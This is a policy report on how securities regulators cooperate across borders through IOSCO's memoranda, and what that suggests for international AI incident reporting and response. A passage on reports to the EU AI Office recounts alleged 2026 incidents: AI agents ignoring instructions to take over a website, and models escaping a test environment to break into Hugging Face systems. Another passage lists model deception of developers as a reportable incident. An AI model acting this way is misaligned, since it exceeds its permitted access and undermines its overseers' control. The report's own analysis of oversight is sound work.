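# Cross-border enforcement cooperation among securities regulators and its lessons for international AI incident response

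## Why a regulator needs help from abroad

A securities regulator is the public body that polices a country's markets in shares, bonds and derivatives, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the United States. Its staff oversee brokers and listed companies and investigate fraud, including insider dealing, which means trading on important information that is not yet public. They can order a bank to hand over account records or a broker to answer questions, but these powers work reliably only at home. Over the past forty years, regulators have therefore built a system in which each uses its powers on behalf of the others. More than 130 of them now belong to its main agreement, according to SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on International Cooperation*. States that fear harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems made or run in other countries face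 a similar problem, and they can learn from the securities system's long record of successes and failures.

### Where a regulator's powers end

In 1980 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US futures markets, began investigating whether a group of traders had manipulated the price of silver. It wanted to question Naji Robert Nahas, who lived in São Paulo and had bought about ten million ounces of silver through American brokers. In 1983 the agency issued a subpoena ordering him to appear in Washington with his documents. After consulting the State Department, it hired a Brazilian lawyer to deliver the subpoena, and the lawyer left copies with Nahas's receptionist and the doormen of his apartment building. Nahas did not respond. A US trial court froze his American assets, about $12 million worth of art, and fined him $5,000 a day for contempt.

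The D.C. Circuit overturned all of that on appeal in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nahas* (1984). Congress had let the CFTC summon witnesses "from any place in the United States", and the judges declined to read those words as covering a foreigner abroad. They reasoned that serving a compulsory order in another country is an exercise of sovereignty there, which breaches international law unless that country consents. Brazil had not consented, and its foreign ministry had sent the US Secretary of State a letter of protest.

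The ruling depended on the wording of one statute, so Congress could change the result, and it did. *Power of CFTC to Issue Subpoenas Extraterritorially Is Expanded* (Beck and Zagaris, 1987) describes a law of November 1986 that let the agency serve subpoenas outside the country in fraud and manipulation cases. But Congress could not make a Brazilian court or police officer enforce a subpoena, so the agency's leverage still depended on what the person owned or wanted in the United States. Britain's Supreme Court set a similar limit in 2021. It decided that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its power to demand documents to obtain an American company's papers held overseas, and the UKSC Blog's *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* summarizes the office's powers as "not global".

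*Institutional mobility in global capital markets* (Hayes and Silvers, 2023) points out that global markets routinely spread the transactions, assets, records, victims and companies in a single case across several states. Investigators who go abroad and ask for documents can commit a crime by doing so. France, for example, has had a blocking law since 1968 that forbids giving commercial information to foreign authorities for use in their proceedings, with imprisonment as a possible penalty.

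### The tools before 2002

*International Legal Assistance in Securities Law Enforcement* (Mann, 1985) describes an investigation that tested most of the older tools. Mann ran the SEC's office for international legal assistance at the time. Just before Kuwait Petroleum Corporation announced that it would buy the American company Santa Fe International, unknown buyers acquired more than 3,000 options that would pay off only if Santa Fe's share price jumped. They bought through Swiss banks, which refused to name them. Other evidence was in London: two former stockbrokers, a hotel's telephone records and a credit card company's files.

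The traditional way to get such evidence is a letter rogatory, in which a court in one country asks a court in another to collect it. The foreign court has no duty to comply. Hayes and Silvers write that these letters tend to languish because most countries give civil securities cases a lower priority than other requests. The Hague Evidence Convention, which more than 60 states have ratified, obliged member states to carry out such requests. But it applied only once a lawsuit had begun, and the SEC usually needs foreign evidence to decide whether to sue. Many states had also joined on the condition that nobody could use the treaty for broad searches before trial.

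Santa Fe was an exception, because the SEC had already sued. In July 1983 it obtained a US court order requesting help from England. The hotel and the credit card company complied, but the two brokers refused, arguing in part that Luxembourg's bank secrecy law bound them. After four days of argument, the High Court in London ordered them to testify. The process took nine months, and the SEC learned only after those four days in court that documents it had been seeking no longer existed.

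The process was slower in Switzerland, where the SEC relied on a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which states gather evidence for one another's criminal cases. The Swiss treaty had been in force since 1977 and required that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The SEC applied in March 1982. Swiss law let the unknown buyers oppose the request, and they did so in secret proceedings where the SEC could neither see nor answer their arguments. In January 1983 the Swiss Supreme Court refused the request because it lacked the facts needed to tell whether the buyers had broken Swiss law. (The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?* says more simply that the court found Swiss law did not punish insider trading. Mann's account fits better with what came next.) The court had left an opening for cases where an insider tipped someone else, and the SEC applied again with more facts. The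 Swiss Supreme Court (1984) granted that request, but the buyers spent another nine months appealing to other Swiss authorities. The last documents arrived a little more than three years after the first request.

The SEC also considered acting alone. In 1984 it suggested that anyone who trades on an American market thereby waives the protection of foreign secrecy laws. Most of the 65 commentators, who included nine foreign governments, were hostile to the idea. Meanwhile, American judges had been ordering foreign banks to produce records despite secrecy laws in the banks' home countries. Mann called such orders a last resort that caused resentment.

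Negotiation between regulators worked better. While the first Santa Fe request was still pending, the United States and Switzerland signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two authorities intend to cooperate. The Swiss banks adopted a companion agreement under which a panel of specialists would judge each SEC request within a fixed time. This arrangement was quick because it covered only insider dealing around takeovers.

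The SEC signed memoranda with authorities in 20 countries before 2002, each with terms suited to the two sides, according to its *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators* (2017). One large agency with a staff of negotiators can manage this, but connecting 130 regulators in pairs would take 8,385 agreements. IOSCO (2022) described the network of bilateral memoranda as "cumbersome to use" without a common set of rules.

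### IOSCO and the agreement of 2002

National securities regulators set standards and cooperate through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which grew out of an association of regulators in the Americas in 1983. Austin's *The Power and Influence of IOSCO in Formulating and Enforcing Securities Regulations* explains that IOSCO's members are agencies rather than states, that no treaty governs it, and that it has no formal status in international law. It is a non-profit organisation based in Spain and funded by its members' fees. Its members oversee more than 95 per cent of the world's securities markets.

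In 1985 Mann named IOSCO as one possible home for a general scheme of evidence gathering, and he hoped that governments would not need a crash or a serious fraud to persuade them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 finally persuaded them, by raising the fear that terrorists had used financial markets to raise money. A month later, IOSCO's *Creation of a Special Project Team* (2001) announced a group under Michel Prada, the head of the French regulator, to work out what IOSCO's members should do. The group drafted the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU), which the members' presidents endorsed in May 2002.

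The drafters finished in seven months, which is fast for an agreement of this kind, because they already had much of the content. In 1991 IOSCO had adopted principles for two-party memoranda. Under them, a regulator should help even if the conduct would be lawful in its own country, use its full domestic powers to do so, and keep what it receives confidential, according to an outline by SEC staff (2004). The attacks created the political will to put these terms into one document for everyone. AI authorities that want to use a crisis in the same way would need to have their terms ready before it came.

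IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) is non-binding. Its signatories state that they do not intend to create legal obligations or override domestic law. No regulator can therefore take another to court for refusing a request, and a signatory can leave on 30 days' notice. Agencies can also sign without waiting for a parliament to ratify the agreement. The Swiss criminal treaty, by contrast, took five years to negotiate.

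Cooperation between securities regulators gets its force from domestic law. When a foreign regulator asks the SEC for a bank's records, the US Exchange Act lets SEC staff use their ordinary investigative powers on that regulator's behalf, whether or not the conduct would break American law. The SEC can then subpoena the bank as it would in a domestic case. SEC staff ranked a regulator's legal power to obtain and share information as the most important factor in whether cooperation is possible, ahead of whether a memorandum exists. Agencies that sign the MMoU promise to use powers their legislatures have already given them, so a regulator without those powers can commit to little.

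Lawyers have not settled whether such nonbinding promises have legal consequences. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, has taken up the subject on the understanding that a nonbinding agreement can still have some legal effects. Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee in June.

### Reporting, response and enforcement

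Every tool described so far is for finding out whether someone broke the law and proving it. An AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, first calls for two other kinds of work. Reporting is telling an authority that something has happened. Response is containing the harm by switching a system off, warning others who run it, and getting services working again. Enforcement comes afterwards, when investigators establish who was responsible and whether to punish them.

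Incident response and enforcement need different kinds of help from abroad, though both are often called "cooperation". An engineer trying to stop a failure needs information within hours, even if it is only a guess, while an enforcement lawyer can wait months for records but needs them to stand up in court. The two activities can also conflict, since a developer who expects every early warning to lead to a penalty has a reason to keep its warnings vague.

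In 2001, IOSCO's members listed contingency planning, which included measures for disorderly markets, and information sharing for the investigation of financial crime as separate areas of work. The second led to the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU), whose signatories agree to help one another enforce securities laws by providing documents, records and witness statements. They can make urgent requests by telephone, but the MMoU sets no deadline for an answer and does not commit them to stop an activity that is doing damage.

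Two provisions come close to the other activities. Under the first, called unsolicited assistance, signatories promise to make reasonable efforts to send each other useful information without waiting for a request. This resembles reporting, except that the sender judges what is useful and the stated purpose is again compliance with the law. The second is the power to freeze assets for a foreign regulator, which IOSCO added in the Enhanced MMoU (EMMoU), a stronger version agreed in 2016 and opened in 2017. A freeze stops stolen money from disappearing, so it does contain harm, but only financial harm.

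An AI arrangement would need all three activities. Some states already require developers to report certain incidents to their own governments, but those reports do not automatically reach the other countries where the same system is running.

### The four-state case

This report uses an invented AI incident involving four imaginary states to test each part of the securities system.

A company in State A develops an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computer systems with little human direction. Hospitals use it to manage appointments and records. The agent runs on the servers of a cloud provider in State B, which stores logs of what the agent received and did and deletes them after 30 days. One day the agent disrupts nine hospitals in State C. The same version is running in State D and has caused no harm there.

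| State | Connection to the incident | What its authority can reach alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer is there | The developer's staff, test results and design records |
| B | The cloud provider is there | The servers, and the logs for 30 days |
| C | Nine hospitals suffer disruption | The hospitals' staff and records |
| D | The same version runs without harm so far | The local organisations that use the agent |

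The authority in C learns of the incident first but has the least power over its cause. Its hospitals can disconnect the agent from their own systems, but the people who can correct the fault or withdraw that version are in A, and the servers are in B. The authority in D has good reason to act but won't know it unless someone in A or C warns it.

Enforcement faces the same difficulty that delayed the SEC in Switzerland. The evidence that would best explain the failure is in B, where nobody has been harmed and the provider may have broken no law. If B's authority could help only when the conduct was unlawful in both states, a rule known as dual illegality, it might have to refuse. There is also less time than in the Santa Fe case, where the London request took nine months even with a sympathetic court. The provider in B would have deleted the logs within the first month.

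Securities regulators acted on this last problem in 1997, when IOSCO's members passed a resolution that for the first time covered how well states ensure that records exist, as well as how they share them. The provider in B has no such duty to keep records, so C's authority has 30 days to identify the cause, find out where the logs are, and persuade somebody in B to save them.

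## Deciding who may join and checking their powers

If State C's authority has to ask State B for the agent's logs, it will be too late to find out that B's law forbids sharing them. IOSCO's members address this risk by examining each regulator's legal powers before they let it sign the MMoU.

### How IOSCO examines an applicant

Only government regulators that belong to IOSCO can apply. The applicant answers the nine questions attached to the MMoU and supplies copies of the laws it relies on. It must show that it can take statements from witnesses and obtain records detailed enough to reconstruct a trade, trace the bank payments and identify the person who really controlled the account. It must also be able to share this material with a foreign authority, even when it has no interest of its own in the case. Other questions cover how long firms must keep records, whether any secrecy or blocking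 law would hinder cooperation, and how the regulator protects the information it receives.

The examiners want to know whether a power would work against someone who resisted. IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to describe the penalties for refusing to hand over records and to explain whether their powers cover people they do not supervise, such as an unregistered broker. An applicant may rely on another body, for instance a court that must approve access to telephone records, but IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* sets four conditions. The other body must act quickly, keep the request confidential and help without judging the merits of the foreign investigation. The people affected must not be able to delay the request with repeated appeals. The Swiss treaty route in the Santa Fe case would have failed the last condition.

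Staff from other regulators do most of the examining. IOSCO's secretariat checks that an application is complete and passes it to one of seven verification teams, whose members have experience of enforcement and cross-border requests. One member, the penholder, questions the applicant, often more than once, which can take several months. The team drafts a report, and the applicant can comment on it before it goes to the Screening Group, which includes all seven teams. The Screening Group then makes a recommendation to the chairs of IOSCO's Board, its committee for growth and emerging markets, and its Monitoring Group, which consists of all the signatories. The three chairs decide after consulting the head of the applicant's regional committee.

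When an applicant faces rejection, the Screening Group must tell it in writing which provisions of the MMoU its law cannot meet, and must hear its case if it asks. The three chairs must do the same before they refuse an application. If they refuse, the applicant can ask IOSCO's Board to review the decision, and the Board can replace it with its own. Because the examiners must name the provisions, a rejected regulator can show its legislature exactly what to change.

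### What the examiners leave out

The examiners only check an applicant's answers against its laws. The MMoU's procedures limit them to assessing legal authority, and IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) sets the same limit. The examiners do not assess how many foreign requests a regulator has answered, how long it took, or whether it has enough staff to answer more.

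There is a case for such a narrow test because a regulator that has never belonged to the network may have little history to judge, and officials from different countries can agree more easily on what a statute permits than on whether a government will keep its word. But a legal check can go out of date without any change in the law. In June 2010, according to an IOSCO announcement carried by DerivSource, the examiners found that Syria's regulator met the requirements. The uprising that became a civil war began nine months later. Signatories are supposed to update their answers when their powers change, but an updated statute wouldn't show whether the regulator still had staff to apply it.

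This gap would matter more for AI. A securities regulator that can obtain bank records can normally read them, whereas an AI authority might have every legal right to inspect a model but no staff able to do it. An AI questionnaire would need to cover technical staff as well as legal powers. It would also need to cover who can be reached outside office hours, since incidents may need an immediate response.

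### Members that fall short

IOSCO encourages regulators to apply for the MMoU even when they know they will fail. They go through the same examination and learn which of their laws fall short. If the three chairs agree, the regulator sends a letter promising to seek the missing powers, and IOSCO adds the regulator to a list attached to Appendix B of the agreement. A regulator can ask IOSCO to keep its listing confidential. Listed regulators cannot make requests under the MMoU, but IOSCO suggests that others may be more willing to help a regulator that has shown it is trying to qualify. The Screening Group also reviews draft laws on request, so a government can find out whether a bill would meet the requirements before its legislature votes.

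The EMMoU has two tiers instead of such a list. To sign, a regulator must already be in the MMoU, or qualify for it at the same time, and must answer further questions about the ACFIT powers. Regulators with all of these powers go on Appendix A.1. Regulators with powers over audit papers, attendance and asset freezes, but not over telephone and internet records, go on Appendix A.2 and can move up later. The SEC joined Appendix A.1 in May 2019. IOSCO wanted an aspirational but achievable standard, and it imposes no penalty on members that stay out.

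Take-up of the EMMoU has been slow. IOSCO began accepting applications in April 2017, and Malaysia, Kenya and Spain brought the number of signatories to 30 in May 2025, according to Mondo Visione. The MMoU had 67 after the same length of time. By the end of 2024 IOSCO had set up a working group to find out why members were not applying as fast as it had expected. The enhanced powers are probably harder to obtain, because access to telephone and internet records raises privacy law issues and is often a police power. IOSCO has also never pressed its members to join the EMMoU as it did with the MMoU.

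### Pressure to join

Over about a decade, IOSCO's members made signing the MMoU, which was at first optional, a condition of membership. In 2005 they resolved that regulators applying to join IOSCO should also sign the agreement. In 2010 they asked regulators on the Appendix B list to apply for full status by 1 January 2013. After that date, IOSCO published the names of those that still lacked full status. Markets Media's *Global Market Abuse Enforcement Drive Ramped Up as Iosco Shames Regulators* counted 30 of them, including Russia, Indonesia and Argentina, which had a seat on IOSCO's Board.

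Penalties followed in September 2013, in a resolution that IOSCO (2013) phased in over a year:

| Date | What happened to members outside the MMoU |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | They could no longer nominate candidates for leadership posts |
| 31 March 2014 | IOSCO asked those already in such posts to step down |
| 30 June 2014 | They lost their places on policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | They lost their votes |

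IOSCO (2014) later extended the committee ban to all other Board committees and task forces. Each regulator's penalties ended as soon as it signed. IOSCO also promised more technical help, since many of these regulators wanted to join but were waiting for their legislatures to act.

It is hard to tell how much the penalties achieved. The number of signatories rose from 67 in June 2010 to 93 in early 2013, while IOSCO was relying on its deadline and the threat of publicity. IOSCO had 97 signatories when it adopted the penalties and 103 when it extended them in 2014, so growth did not speed up. This is weak evidence against the penalties, because the regulators that had not yet signed probably had the hardest laws to change. By the end of 2024, IOSCO had 130 signatories, and only seven full members were not signatories, six of them on the Appendix B list. Belize joined in 2026, according to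 Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

Before there were any penalties, at least two states changed their laws to join. South Korea and Uruguay closed the gaps that the examiners had found and moved from the Appendix B list to full status in 2010, according to the announcement that DerivSource carried.

The Philippines tried for much longer to join, without success. Its regulator applied in 2003 and again in 2014, and IOSCO turned it down both times because Philippine bank secrecy law stopped it from obtaining account records directly and passing them abroad. *Senate Bill No. 1595* (Escudero, 2017) proposed to let the regulator subpoena banks in its own formal investigations or at a foreign regulator's request. Escudero argued that signing the MMoU would admit the country to two regional schemes for selling investment funds across borders, and warned that staying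 out could restrict flows of foreign money. He did not mention IOSCO votes. In September 2025, the regulator was still asking for the secrecy law to be lifted (Manila Bulletin, *SEC calls for lifting bank secrecy law to attract investors*, 2025).

Escudero's argument suggests that legislators care more about market access than a committee seat. Some regulators have already made market access depend on cooperation. Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* reports that India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country whose regulator had signed the MMoU or a two-party agreement with India's regulator. Hong Kong expected overseas companies seeking a stock exchange listing to come from places with adequate arrangements for cooperation. AI authorities could copy this by making it harder to sell a system from a state that will not share evidence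 about it. But the Philippine case shows that even a real economic cost may not persuade a legislature that values secrecy.

### A law that lets one regulator act for another

The hardest of IOSCO's nine questions for AI authorities would be whether a regulator can help a foreign authority when it has no interest of its own in the matter. Agencies often can't, because legislatures give them powers for particular purposes. Congress gave the SEC subpoena power to investigate violations of American securities law, which was little use to a foreign regulator whose suspect had broken only foreign law.

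Congress removed the obstacle in 1988 with what is now section 21(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets SEC staff investigate for a foreign regulator even when the conduct breaks no American law. The foreign regulator must state that it is investigating a possible breach of securities rules it administers. Before agreeing, the SEC must consider whether the regulator has promised to help in return and whether helping would harm the public interest of the United States. The SEC may refuse a request even if the regulator meets these conditions.

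An AI statute could follow this text closely, but AI laws vary much more between countries than securities laws do. Securities regulators broadly agree on what counts as misconduct, and the MMoU lists the subjects it covers, such as insider dealing and the licensing of brokers. China's rules for generative AI, by contrast, also control political content. A democratic state would not want to force a company to produce evidence for a case about banned speech, and the public interest test would let it refuse. Legislators could avoid many of these disputes by limiting the power to an agreed list of incidents, such as physical injury or the disruption of hospitals and power grids.

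### Putting the questions to AI authorities

Nobody screens AI authorities the way IOSCO screens securities regulators. If the main AI authorities answered IOSCO's screening questions in late 2026, their answers would differ widely.

The European Union has the broadest powers written specifically for AI. Its AI Act divides them between the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities, which police most other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model through technical access that can include source code, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have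 agreed to protect it.

But these powers exist to check compliance with EU law. The Act doesn't expressly let the AI Office use them on behalf of a foreign authority whose case raises no question under EU rules. The Office could often still help, because a model that causes harm abroad may well be on sale in Europe too. If so, the Office could open its own case and share the results.

The United States has no general federal AI statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel them to do anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand documents from most companies. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which closely resembles the SEC's provision, it can also gather evidence for a foreign agency even if no American law has been broken. The foreign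 case must concern fraud, deception or conduct substantially similar to what the FTC polices. A request from State C might qualify if the developer had misled hospitals about the agent's safety, but the case would be weaker if the agent had simply failed for technical reasons. The Act will lapse in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

Two American states have gone further than Congress in regulating developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties. State officials may pass those reports to the bodies listed in the law, which include the governor and the federal government but no foreign authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's financial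 regulator, while the Attorney General brings cases.

Britain relies on its existing regulators. Its AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, but under voluntary arrangements. The data protection regulator can demand information, inspect systems that handle personal data and impose fines. A 2024 Act also applies the principle behind the SEC's provision to a neighbouring field, letting the Competition and Markets Authority use its investigative powers on behalf of overseas competition and consumer authorities.

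China's lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration. Under measures issued in 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide technical support. But the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. Applicants to IOSCO must disclose such laws, and signatories declare that none should prevent the exchange of information.

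| Authority | Compel documents | Inspect a model | Fine | Gather evidence for a foreign authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | No express power; can share under a confidentiality agreement |
| EU: national market surveillance authorities | Yes | Yes, for the systems they police | Yes | No express power; can share under a confidentiality agreement |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Only by agreement | No | No |
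| US: Federal Trade Commission | Yes | No specific power | In some cases, mainly for breach of a rule or an earlier order | Yes, for fraud, deception and similar conduct |
| California: Office of Emergency Services | No; receives incident reports | No | No | No |
| California: Attorney General | Yes | No specific power | Through the courts | No express power |
| New York: Attorney General, under the RAISE Act from 2027 | Yes | No specific power | Through the courts | No express power |
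| UK: AI Security Institute | No | Only by agreement | No | No |
| UK: data protection regulator | Yes | Yes, if it handles personal data | Yes | Can assist on data protection law |
| UK: Competition and Markets Authority | Yes | Limited | Yes | Yes, for competition and consumer authorities |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sharing needs official approval |

The authorities with the strongest powers over AI models have no clear power to use them on behalf of foreign authorities. The FTC and the Competition and Markets Authority can do this, but only in consumer and competition cases. Most places therefore need only a small change in law. A state with a working AI regulator could add a provision like section 21(a)(2) without creating a new agency.

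State B would need more than that, because its cloud provider isn't an AI developer. The AI Office addresses its demands for information to model providers, and SB 53 places its duties on developers, so an authority modeled on either might have no power over the company that holds the logs. IOSCO's examiners would notice this gap, since they check for powers over people the regulator doesn't supervise. They might not notice the 30-day deletion, because although IOSCO treats five years as the norm for trade records, it sets no minimum for the internet records covered by the EMMoU and expects signatories to share only what exists. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems. Applicants to an AI agreement should have to state how long hosting companies must keep an agent's logs, and whether anyone can order them to keep the logs longer.

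### Technical institutes and regulators

The British institute and the American center would fail IOSCO's questionnaire because neither can compel anyone to hand over documents. They may still understand a failing model better than any regulator does, and an AI agreement that admitted only bodies with compulsory powers would lose that expertise. But if it admitted institutes on equal terms, a state could join and then be unable to help when a company refused to cooperate.

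IOSCO's affiliate members, which include industry bodies, take part in its discussions and training, but only ordinary and associate members that are government regulators can sign the MMoU. AI institutes could have a similar role without signing, helping to read logs and reproduce failures while regulators handle the requests. An institute could become a full signatory under IOSCO's rule on relying on other bodies, but only if a regulator in its own country had agreed to use its powers promptly on the institute's behalf, without reconsidering the merits of each foreign case.

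Subnational bodies could also sign. Canada regulates securities through its provinces, and the Ontario and Québec regulators have each signed the MMoU. The head of Ontario's commission became a vice-chair of IOSCO's Board in 2026. California's Attorney General could likewise join an AI agreement if the state legislature first gave the office power to collect evidence for a foreign authority.

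## Reporting an AI incident and warning other states

For a warning to reach State D, the company has to tell a government about the incident, and that government has to tell others. Since 2023, legislators have written several laws about reporting by companies but very little about warnings between governments, although treaties have for decades covered such warnings about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents.

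### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed deadlines in Article 73. It applies to companies that supply "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, policing and medical devices. They must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
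- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The company must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the harm, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident affects infrastructure or involves a widespread breach of the rules. The company may send an incomplete report first. It must warn the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The authority must act within seven days.

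No company has to report an incident under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act yet, because the article covers only high-risk systems and no system meets the legal definition until the rules that set it apply. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up authorities (Council of the EU, 2026).

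The European reporting duty already in operation, Article 55, covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most leading developers have signed, sets specific deadlines. Signatories report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of infrastructure, and within five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The deadline is ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

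California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to actual harm
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
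- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

China has no general law on AI incidents. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover but set no deadline. Most other failures would fall under rules on network security incidents that took effect in November 2025. Under these rules, ordinary network operators have four hours to report an incident above a set size, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

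| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Must the authority warn another state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the member state where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | No effect before December 2027 | Only through the European Commission, for other EU states |
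| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Voluntary | No |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to an office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
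| China, generative AI measures | Providers, to the responsible authority | None | In force | No |
| China, network incident rules | Network operators, to the cyberspace administration or the authority for their sector | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force | No |

None of these rules requires a government to warn a state outside its own legal system. Article 73 comes closest, since it requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, and the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products can then pass the information to other member states. Any warning to a country outside the EU would be voluntary.

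Even the EU's reporting rules have a gap. Under the amended Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model must generally report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Office must then promptly inform the member state where the company, or its legal representative, is based. The amendment does not expressly require the Office to inform the state where people were harmed.

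### The first reports to the AI Office

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how much Article 55 leaves to a company's own judgement. In May, thousands of the company's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary for a compliance training firm, points out that the event hardly fits the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure stopped. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company filed it "without undue delay", as the standard requires.

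In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. In another incident, known as RubyGems, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act isn't clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them.

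*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. The Commission had the broadest powers over AI models of any authority, but it was still relying on the companies for a basic count. That same month, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

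### Reporting rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have less to work with than the EU does. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills, as they stood on 30 July, in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, Britain, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China. The researchers found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. They also recorded 78 places in the material where they looked for such a duty and confirmed that there was none.

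They judged each provision by whether it names a body to report to, an event that sets off the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for staying silent. Only six of the 27 have a definite deadline:

- Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours.
- A Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI allows 72 hours.
- Article 73 has the EU's graduated schedule, and the amendment for systems under the AI Office repeats it.
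- The Code of Practice has its own schedule.

The others use words such as "promptly", leave the period to future rules or another reporting regime, or don't mention time. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report.

Only the two AI Act provisions and the Brazilian court rule have both a deadline and a consequence. The mapping classifies the AI Act provisions as binding law in force, but both depend on the postponed definition of high-risk systems. For now, only the Brazilian rule can work, and it applies to judges and court staff.

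Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force that requires developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. South Korea is the only country in the sample that has passed its own binding obligations on those developers, but the law does not cover incident reporting. Financial firms there have voluntary guidance on reporting AI incidents to their supervisor. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty of any kind. India deliberately left penalties out of two of its documents to encourage organisations to report incidents, which is a reasonable choice if underreporting is the greater danger.

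Every duty in the sample requires one organisation to report on what it controls. No public body has the job of combining the reports, so if the same fault appeared in several companies' systems, nobody would be responsible for noticing. The same gap would exist between states.

The count treats a line of guidance and an act of parliament as one provision each, so it measures coverage better than strength. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a separate review by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, had similar findings. It assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses, and exchanging risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps. Both reviews would miss private arrangements between governments.

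### Which incidents the rules would catch

A deadline is no use if the event never counts as an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and then tried them on real cases. Drawing on AI laws and on rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, they reduced 27 possible tests to eight:

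1. AI was a cause of the incident.
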